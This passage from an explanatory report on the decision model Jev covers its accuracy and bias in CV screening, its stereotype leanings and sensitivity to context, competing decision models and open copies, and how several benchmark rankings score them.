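| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.636 | 46% | 72% | 7.17 s | $9.32 |

Jev ranked candidates about as well as the two LLMs, at a much lower price, while Laya did little better than chance. But none of the four did well. Jev scored a suitable candidate above an unsuitable one only 63% of the time, and it would have rejected 43% of the suitable candidates. The labels may partly explain the poor results, because the team counted a "potential fit" as suitable, and recruiters could reasonably disagree about who has potential.

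For the bias test, the team used 572 other CVs without names, for 11 jobs ranging from retail associate to finance director. They added one line at the top of each CV and left the rest unchanged. The line either stated a gender, ethnicity or region of origin, or gave a name associated with one. They also scored the original CVs seven times to measure random variation in the scores.

The table shows how many points Jev added or took away, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with the same CV presented as a man's, a white person's or a North American's:

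| Group | Compared with | Attribute stated | Name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| Black | White | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| Asian | White | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| Hispanic | White | +0.09 | +0.18 |
| From Europe | From North America | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| From Africa | From North America | +0.37 | +0.11 |
| From the Middle East | From North America | +0.15 | −0.02 |
| From Asia | From North America | 0.00 | −0.06 |

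All the differences of 0.09 points or more are statistically significant but tiny. Jev slightly favored women over men, and Black and Hispanic applicants over white ones. It scored CVs with Asian names slightly lower than those with white names, though stating that the applicant was Asian made no clear difference. Even the largest effect, 0.37 points, is smaller than the typical variation of 0.5 points between Jev's scores for the same CV. Over many applicants, however, a consistent preference remains after the random variation averages out.

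Small differences matter most near a cut-off. The team put each altered CV back among its 40 to 64 unaltered competitors and checked whether it stayed in the top five. With a man's name, 8.2% of the shortlisted CVs dropped out, compared with 2.7% with a woman's name and 2.9% when the team reran Jev with no changes. The 11 jobs had only 55 shortlist places in total, so 8.2% is four or five CVs.

Neither LLM showed a statistically significant effect on scores or ranks, but this doesn't mean they are fairer. The differences between groups were about as large for GPT-6 Luna as for Jev, but Luna's scores varied eight times as much from run to run, which could hide a bias of that size. When the team scored the same CVs again, an average of 30% of Luna's usual shortlist and 18% of GPT-6.1 Sol's fell outside the top five. Candidates could therefore lose an interview by chance, which is unfair even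 if it may not be discrimination.

Laya always gave the same CV the same score, but adding almost any line moved a CV down, usually by one or two places. This also happened in the comparison groups, so much of the effect came from adding a line rather than from its content.

Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that Jev is suitable for large-scale screening if companies audit it for fairness and keep people involved. The bias results lend this some support, but the accuracy results are a good reason not to let Jev reject anyone on its own. The test also did not cover disability, religion, social class or combinations such as being both Black and a woman. Real CVs can reveal a person's background through schools, clubs and career gaps as well as names. An average over 11 jobs could also hide a preference for men in one job and for women in another.

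### Bias in the answers Jev doesn't choose

Imperatrice and colleagues also found only small differences when they asked Jev what opening price to offer a car buyer. They used 125 names and collected 25,000 responses, half of them to requests that stated the buyer's ethnicity and gender. When the request stated ethnicity, Jev's average price was $12.30 lower for Black customers than for white customers, which was the only clear difference by ethnicity. The possible prices ranged from $28,750 to $30,895. Every request also described the buyer as a bank systems analyst living in an affluent neighbourhood, which left little to infer from a name.

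Jev's probabilities can lean towards stereotypes when the text doesn't give enough information to answer a question. Mozo Quesada and colleagues at the University of Málaga tested Jev on BBQ, a benchmark that includes many such questions. The right choice for these is an option such as "Can't answer", which Jev chose 99.5% of the time. But the probability it gave to the other options leaned towards the stereotype in all eleven categories, including age, religion and disability. Asked whether a judge or a line cook speaks proper English, Jev put 0.64 on the option for not knowing, 0.36 on the judge and 0.00 on the cook.

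A program that uses only the top answer would treat the judge and the cook alike, but one that ranks people by the probabilities would treat them differently. Removing the option to abstain is also risky. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a test in which this turned Jev's abstentions into stereotyped choices with a confidence of 0.79.

They also describe two earlier audits that reached different conclusions. One found that changing a pronoun shifted the verdicts of Jev and Laya by 1% to 18% on pairs of occupations. The other found no demographic effect in 150 scenarios with Jev. They attribute some of the disagreement to differences in how the tests were built.

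### Choosing what Jev gets to read

Rao, of the IT services firm Persistent Systems, argues in VentureBeat that because Jev doesn't explain its answers, developers are responsible for the context. Rao asked several models whether it was going to rain today. An LLM worked out what information it needed before making a prediction, but Jev just returned an answer. A person reading an LLM's reply can notice that it has assumed the wrong city, but Jev's reply would not reveal that mistake. The developer therefore has to decide in advance what information the question requires, such as a place and a current forecast, and put it in the state.

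Rao describes the answer as true or false, but a noul near 0.5 would suggest uncertainty. It still wouldn't show whether the forecast was uncertain or missing. Rao calls designing the context the most important skill for people who build with AI. Firms like Persistent Systems sell that kind of work, but Rao's argument is sound.

Adding more context doesn't always help, because irrelevant details can change Jev's answers. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev to sentence a shoplifter to between three and nine months, and began each request with the sum of two dice. The case was identical each time, but the average sentence was 6.34 months when the sum was 2 and 6.81 months when it was 12. The name is the obvious detail to leave out of a CV, but a school or an address may reveal much the same information.

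In hiring, the developer's employer may also have legal duties. Ul Haq and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and that New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Article 86 of the AI Act, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, provides a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The company using the system must provide that explanation, and a score of 0.31 alone would not be enough.

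## Competitors, open copies and rankings

Companies that want a decision model now have alternatives to Jev. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, now ranks decision models from 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and developers can download dozens of open copies for free. Three public rankings compare these models, and Jev's place varies a good deal among them.

### The competing products

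OpenAI was one of the first large companies to follow TypeSafe. Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *Decision-Modelle* on 7 October that one product had become a class of products within three weeks. OpenAI's Decisions API has the same three question types as Jev, though OpenAI calls a yes/no question a `predicate` instead of a `noul`. OpenAI recommends the API for probabilities, choices and scales. For extracting details from a text or writing reasons, it recommends its older Structured Outputs feature, in which an LLM fills in a format that the developer defines.

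Microsoft followed within a week with a competing model. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reports that the company made Microsoft-Decision-1 by training the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B to score options in a single pass. Microsoft plans to replace Qwen with its own models and OpenAI's. It charges the same price as TypeSafe.

The table lists some of the main competitors, with a date by which each was available. Most of the prices come from a list that Saxena and colleagues published in early November.

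| Model | Company | Available by | Price per million input tokens | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions API | OpenAI | 7 October | $0.10 | Has the same model name and input price as the LLM GPT-6 Luna |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Microsoft | 13 October | $0.042 | Available in Microsoft's cloud |
| Decider | Perplexity | 18 October | $0.02 | Costs less than half as much as Jev |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 18 October | $0.15 (Clef Omni) | Sorts the options before the model reads them |
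| Mammoth 27B | Baseten | End of October | $0.10 | Declines to answer unusually often |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | Early November | $0.042 | Scored higher than Jev at judging AI-written replies |
| Snap 1.3 | Subquadratic | 7 December | $0.04 | Accepts 384,000 tokens, 12 times Jev's limit |

Google joined the competition on 11 November. *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) describes a service that accepts other kinds of input besides text and can answer 1,000 questions in one pass. Jev's image support is still experimental. NVIDIA plans to release Nemotron 3.5 Decision, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, in mid-December (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Plans to Release Eight-Billion-Parameter Decision Model in Mid-December*, 2026).

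Most of these companies charge about as much per token as TypeSafe or less, but their bills can still differ widely because some models reread the document for every question and their makers charge for it each time. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that answering 15 questions about a document took about 63,000 input tokens with Fastino Labs' GLiDE and 9,000 with Nace AI's Drex Max. GLiDE also charges a third more per token than Drex Max, so the same document costs about nine times as much. For a company that asks many questions about each ticket, the total price per ticket is a more useful comparison than the price per token.

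### The open copies

By 5 October, less than three weeks after the launch, a tracker on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, listed 66 projects inspired by Jev. According to PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for AI programmers, 33 of the projects trained an existing model for the task. Another 18 read the option probabilities from an LLM without training it, and four used diffusion models, which fill in all parts of an answer at once. The other 11 were explanations, benchmarks, or older tools that supporters said already did the same thing. Thirty of the projects had weights that anyone could download.

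Kev, one of the earliest trained copies, is free and small enough to run on a laptop, but in the tests at Scale AI it was well behind Jev at judging replies to hard questions. Large companies contributed open models too, including Strands Decider 2B, which Amazon engineers released by early October.

Running such a model became much easier on 29 September, when Ollama (2026) added support for decision models. Ollama is a program for running open models on one's own computer. It offered Nimble, a nine-billion-parameter model from Bespoke Labs, and two smaller models from Together AI. In a Pac-Man demonstration, Nimble averaged 91 milliseconds per decision on a high-end MacBook Pro. The models are free to use this way, and the text they process doesn't have to leave the computer.

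Ollama also copied TypeSafe's request format, including the last part of the internet address. A developer with a program written for Jev may therefore be able to switch by changing little more than the server and the model name, but would still have to set the thresholds again, because 0.90 from Nimble may not mean the same as 0.90 from Jev.

### JevBench and the price of being expensive

The earliest of the three rankings is JevBench, run by the model comparison site Benchmark Heaven and unrelated to Feng's benchmark of the same name. For Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026), dated 20 September, the site gave 21 systems the same 534 decisions, 220 of them hard. It scored each system from 0 to 100 on intelligence, calibration, speed and cost, then took the geometric mean:

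score = (intelligence × calibration × speed × cost)^(1/4)

Intelligence is accuracy, with fixed weights for the easy, standard, judging and hard tasks. Jev got 100% of the easy tasks right and 74.1% of the hard ones. These are some of the results:

| System | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost | Overall score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 | 75.4 | 1 |
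| SemIf | 86 | 73 | 84 | 59 | 74.7 | 2 |
| Laya | 63 | 62 | 71 | 86 | 70.1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97 | 90 | 78 | 28 | 66.2 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96 | 97 | 72 | 17 | 57.8 | 15 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, an LLM from OpenAI, was more accurate than Jev and better calibrated, yet it came eleventh because of its price. The ranking uses a geometric mean of four scores, so one low score reduces the result sharply. An ordinary average of the same scores would have given Luna about 73 points and fourth place. If only intelligence and calibration counted, DeepSeek would have been first, Luna second and Jev third. Laya, which made far more mistakes than any of these, ranked above Luna because it costs almost nothing to run.

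The cost scores fit a scale on which a tenfold increase in price lowers the score by about 30 points, however small the amounts are. Luna costs about 20 cents more than Jev per thousand decisions. If a misrouted ticket costs $2, Luna justifies its higher price by preventing just one more error per 10,000 decisions. On the benchmark's mix of tasks, it made about six fewer errors than Jev per hundred. JevBench is a reasonable guide for someone who needs millions of cheap decisions, but it ranks these two models in the wrong order for most companies whose mistakes are expensive.

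The service classifier.dev runs Jev and scored 84.8, higher than any system in the ranking. Benchmark Heaven left it unranked to avoid counting the same model twice. At full use, its subscription works out to a twelfth of Jev's price, which accounts for nearly all of the nine-point difference between its score and Jev's.

Small differences between Jev and the open copies mean little in Benchmark Heaven's ranking. Nobody charges for most of the copies, so Benchmark Heaven estimated their prices. To imitate a busy service, it also doubled the response times of models on its own servers or in free demonstrations, and added 0.15 seconds for those on its own servers. SemIf was 0.7 points behind Jev, so slightly different assumptions could have put it first.

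In early October, PyTorchKR listed two newer models, Cygnet (73.7) and Winnow-12B (73.2), ahead of Jev (72.1). Jev's score had fallen since September even though TypeSafe hadn't yet released a new version of the model, so scores from different versions of JevBench aren't comparable.

### The Jev Decision Index and its private tests

An engineer at Hugging Face who goes by apolinário runs the Jev Decision Index, an unofficial project whose scoring code is public and doesn't factor in price. By early October the index covered 70 models, all tested on the same 38 benchmarks. Jev scored 57.91 points, ahead of every open model. Surogate Rune 26B-A4B scored 57.44 and Decider chat scored 57.33. Decider chat is Google's Gemma 4 31B with a method for reading the option probabilities and no extra training.

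Two weeks later, the index was much larger and had a different formula. The Stochastic Parrot's *Jev Decision Index* (2026), an audit that an AI model wrote for an automated news site, reports that public benchmarks now make up only 20% of the full score. Private tests of the same skills make up 50%, and private tasks from new subject areas make up the other 30%. Only the index's operators can run the private tests. The audit could recalculate the scores from their parts, but it couldn't check whether the private questions were fair or their answers correct.

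A model's training data may include public test questions, as Deußer and colleagues suspected of Jev's, so there is good reason to keep questions private. But everyone else then has to trust the people who wrote the hidden tests.

The private tests affect the middle of the ranking more than the top. If the models were ranked by the public benchmarks alone, the same model would be first and seven of the top ten would stay in the top ten. But the typical model would move six places, and 52 of the 174 would move ten or more.

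By 19 October, Jev 1.14 ranked 13th of 174 models, with 61.53 points, and 20th on the public benchmarks alone. The lower public rank could mean that some of the copies were tuned to the public questions, but this is weak evidence because the typical model's two ranks also differ by about seven places. Jev's fall from the top is clearer, since all 12 models above it were more than 0.9 points ahead, and two weeks earlier no open model had been ahead.

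### The Artificial Analysis Decision Index

The first version of this index gave equal weight to four tests, which covered factual knowledge, very hard exam questions, choosing when to call a tool, and recognising harmful requests. Saxena and colleagues list Liquid's d1-ultra at 65, Jev 1.14 at 57, Perplexity's Decider at 56, Microsoft-Decision-1 at 54, OpenAI's decision model at 48 and Clef Omni at 44. They also list Mammoth at 65.9, but that score came from Mammoth's makers.

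Microsoft's result shows why buyers need such rankings. Smith reports Microsoft's claim that its model had the highest accuracy on 36 benchmarks with nearly 150,000 questions. In the independent test, the model was three points behind Jev. Both results could be right, since the tests differ, but a company couldn't tell from Microsoft's figures alone how the model does on tests that Microsoft didn't choose.

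On 8 November, Artificial Analysis replaced this index with a second version, in which private data makes up 45% instead of 25%. It has six parts:

| Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Paperclip | 30% | Answer 15 questions about a CV, receipt, invoice or research paper, all correctly |
| EvalSafe-O*NET-AA | 15% | Make judgements about workplace documents |
| AA-Omniscience-Decision | 15% | Answer factual questions or admit to not knowing |
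| HLE-MultiChoice | 15% | Answer very hard exam questions or decline |
| AA-Symmetry | 15% | Give the same answer when the question is rephrased |
| When2Call | 10% | Decide when to call a tool |

TypeSafe developed the original O*NET benchmark, which might give Jev a slight advantage on that part.

For every test except AA-Symmetry, the new score combines accuracy and calibration. If p is the probability of the model's chosen answer, and c is 1 when that answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, each question earns:

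score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

An answer that the model gives a probability of 0.9 earns 99.5 points if it is right and 9.5 if it is wrong. At a probability of 0.5, it earns 87.5 if right and 37.5 if wrong. A model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" gets 50 either way.

Apart from the scaling, this is the same formula as RLCR's reward, so honest probabilities earn the highest average score.

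Artificial Analysis describes the score as the average payoff over every threshold. Suppose a program with threshold t gains 1 − t when it acts on a right answer, loses t when it acts on a wrong one, and gets nothing for passing the question on. It acts only if t is below p. Adding up the results over all thresholds gives p − p²/2 for a right answer and −p²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives the part of the formula that follows the 1. The index can therefore be used to rank models without reference to a particular threshold, though a company that already has one may prefer a model that ranks lower.

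In the Paperclip test, which has the largest weight, a model passes a document only if it gets all 15 answers right. Drex Max got 97% of individual answers right but passed only 63% of documents, as expected if its errors were independent (0.97^15 ≈ 0.63). Claude Haiku 5.5, an LLM that reasons before answering, got 99% of answers right and passed 92% of documents. The stricter measure is the relevant one for a company that processes invoices automatically, because one wrong field can spoil the whole invoice.

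AA-Symmetry gives a question 0 if the preferred option changes when the question is rephrased. Otherwise, it subtracts from 100 the change in that option's probability, measured on the same scale as Jev's confidence number. If a model gives an option 0.97 in one version of a yes/no question and 0.87 in another, it loses 20 points. Mammoth scored 96, largely because its answers were consistently uncertain. The dummy in Feng's test did well for a similar reason.

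In the first results for version 2, Drex Max and GLiDE scored 73 points and Mammoth 72. Artificial Analysis ran these tests itself, so Mammoth's makers were apparently right to place it near the top. Two LLMs that reason before answering scored higher, Claude Haiku 5.5 with 77 and GPT-6 Luna with 76, but they were far slower and more expensive. Luna took 11.34 seconds per task and cost $1,530 per million tasks, compared with 0.275 seconds and $102 for Drex Max.

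### The latest standings

The order has changed again since then. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026), published on 7 December, puts Subquadratic's Snap 1.3 first with 77 points, ahead of Liquid's d1.3-ultra and Base Labs' Bison 31B with 76 each. The ranking changes every few weeks, so a one-point lead is no reason to choose Snap over the other two.

Part of Snap's improvement also comes from answering fewer questions. On the hard exam questions, the previous version attempted 50% and got 9% of all the questions right, while Snap 1.3 attempts 22% and gets 2% right. The share of its attempts that were correct fell from about 18% to 9%, but its score rose because declining earns 50 points and a confident mistake earns far fewer. Declining is often right, but the index applies the same penalty for a second opinion whether it costs a tenth of a cent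 or 20 cents. Snap also now gets everything right on 69% of documents, up from 62%, which is useful to any customer.

Jev isn't among the leaders in either version. It stood out mainly for speed in the November results, where Jev 1.14 took 92 milliseconds per task, behind only Celeris-1.1 Decision (56) and Elephant 9B (70). Given that speed and its 13th place on Hugging Face in October, Jev is a fast model with good but no longer leading accuracy. Saxena and colleagues write that TypeSafe found little difference between versions 1.13 and 1.14 on its own benchmark.

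### What the quick copying suggests

Jev's format was easy to copy. Within five days of the launch, SemIf nearly matched Jev on JevBench, and Decider chat later came within 0.6 points of Jev on the Hugging Face index. Neither had extra training. OpenAI lists its decision model under the same name as one of its LLMs, which suggests that OpenAI didn't need a new model either. If a good LLM already has most of what is needed, TypeSafe's undisclosed architecture and training method can't be the only way to get Jev's results.

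Matching Jev in every respect was harder. In September, SemIf had 73 points for calibration and Jev had 83, and none of the ranked copies was more accurate than Jev. According to the tracker on Hugging Face, reading probabilities from an existing LLM reproduces Jev's format and speed but not its training or calibration. Another small copy in JevBench, open-alternative-jev, got 72% of a set of yes/no questions right, but only 21% when Benchmark Heaven listed "no" before "yes". Guessing would have got about half right. A copy with a respectable average can therefore still fail badly after a change that a programmer might assume is harmless.

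Competitors copied Jev quickly, but that doesn't show how hard it was to invent. TypeSafe started in 2024, when open models were much weaker and nobody knew whether developers would want a model that can't write. Its competitors had a finished product to examine, a request format to copy and proof that people would pay. They could also test their models against Jev's answers for a few dollars.

Losing the lead matters for TypeSafe's future because customers can switch to a similar service at the same price or lower, and several competitors are now more accurate. The company can still compete on speed, reliability and ease of use, which these rankings cover only partly. Its planned improvements may also help it regain the lead, which has already changed several times in under three months.

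The largest gap in the comparison is languages other than English. PyTorchKR points out that JevBench and the Jev Decision Index use only English data, and that only two of the 70 models on the early index had Korean among their listed languages. In the Bonn tests, some of Jev's clearest leads over the open LLMs were in languages other than English, so a copy that matches Jev in English may be much worse in Korean or Hausa.
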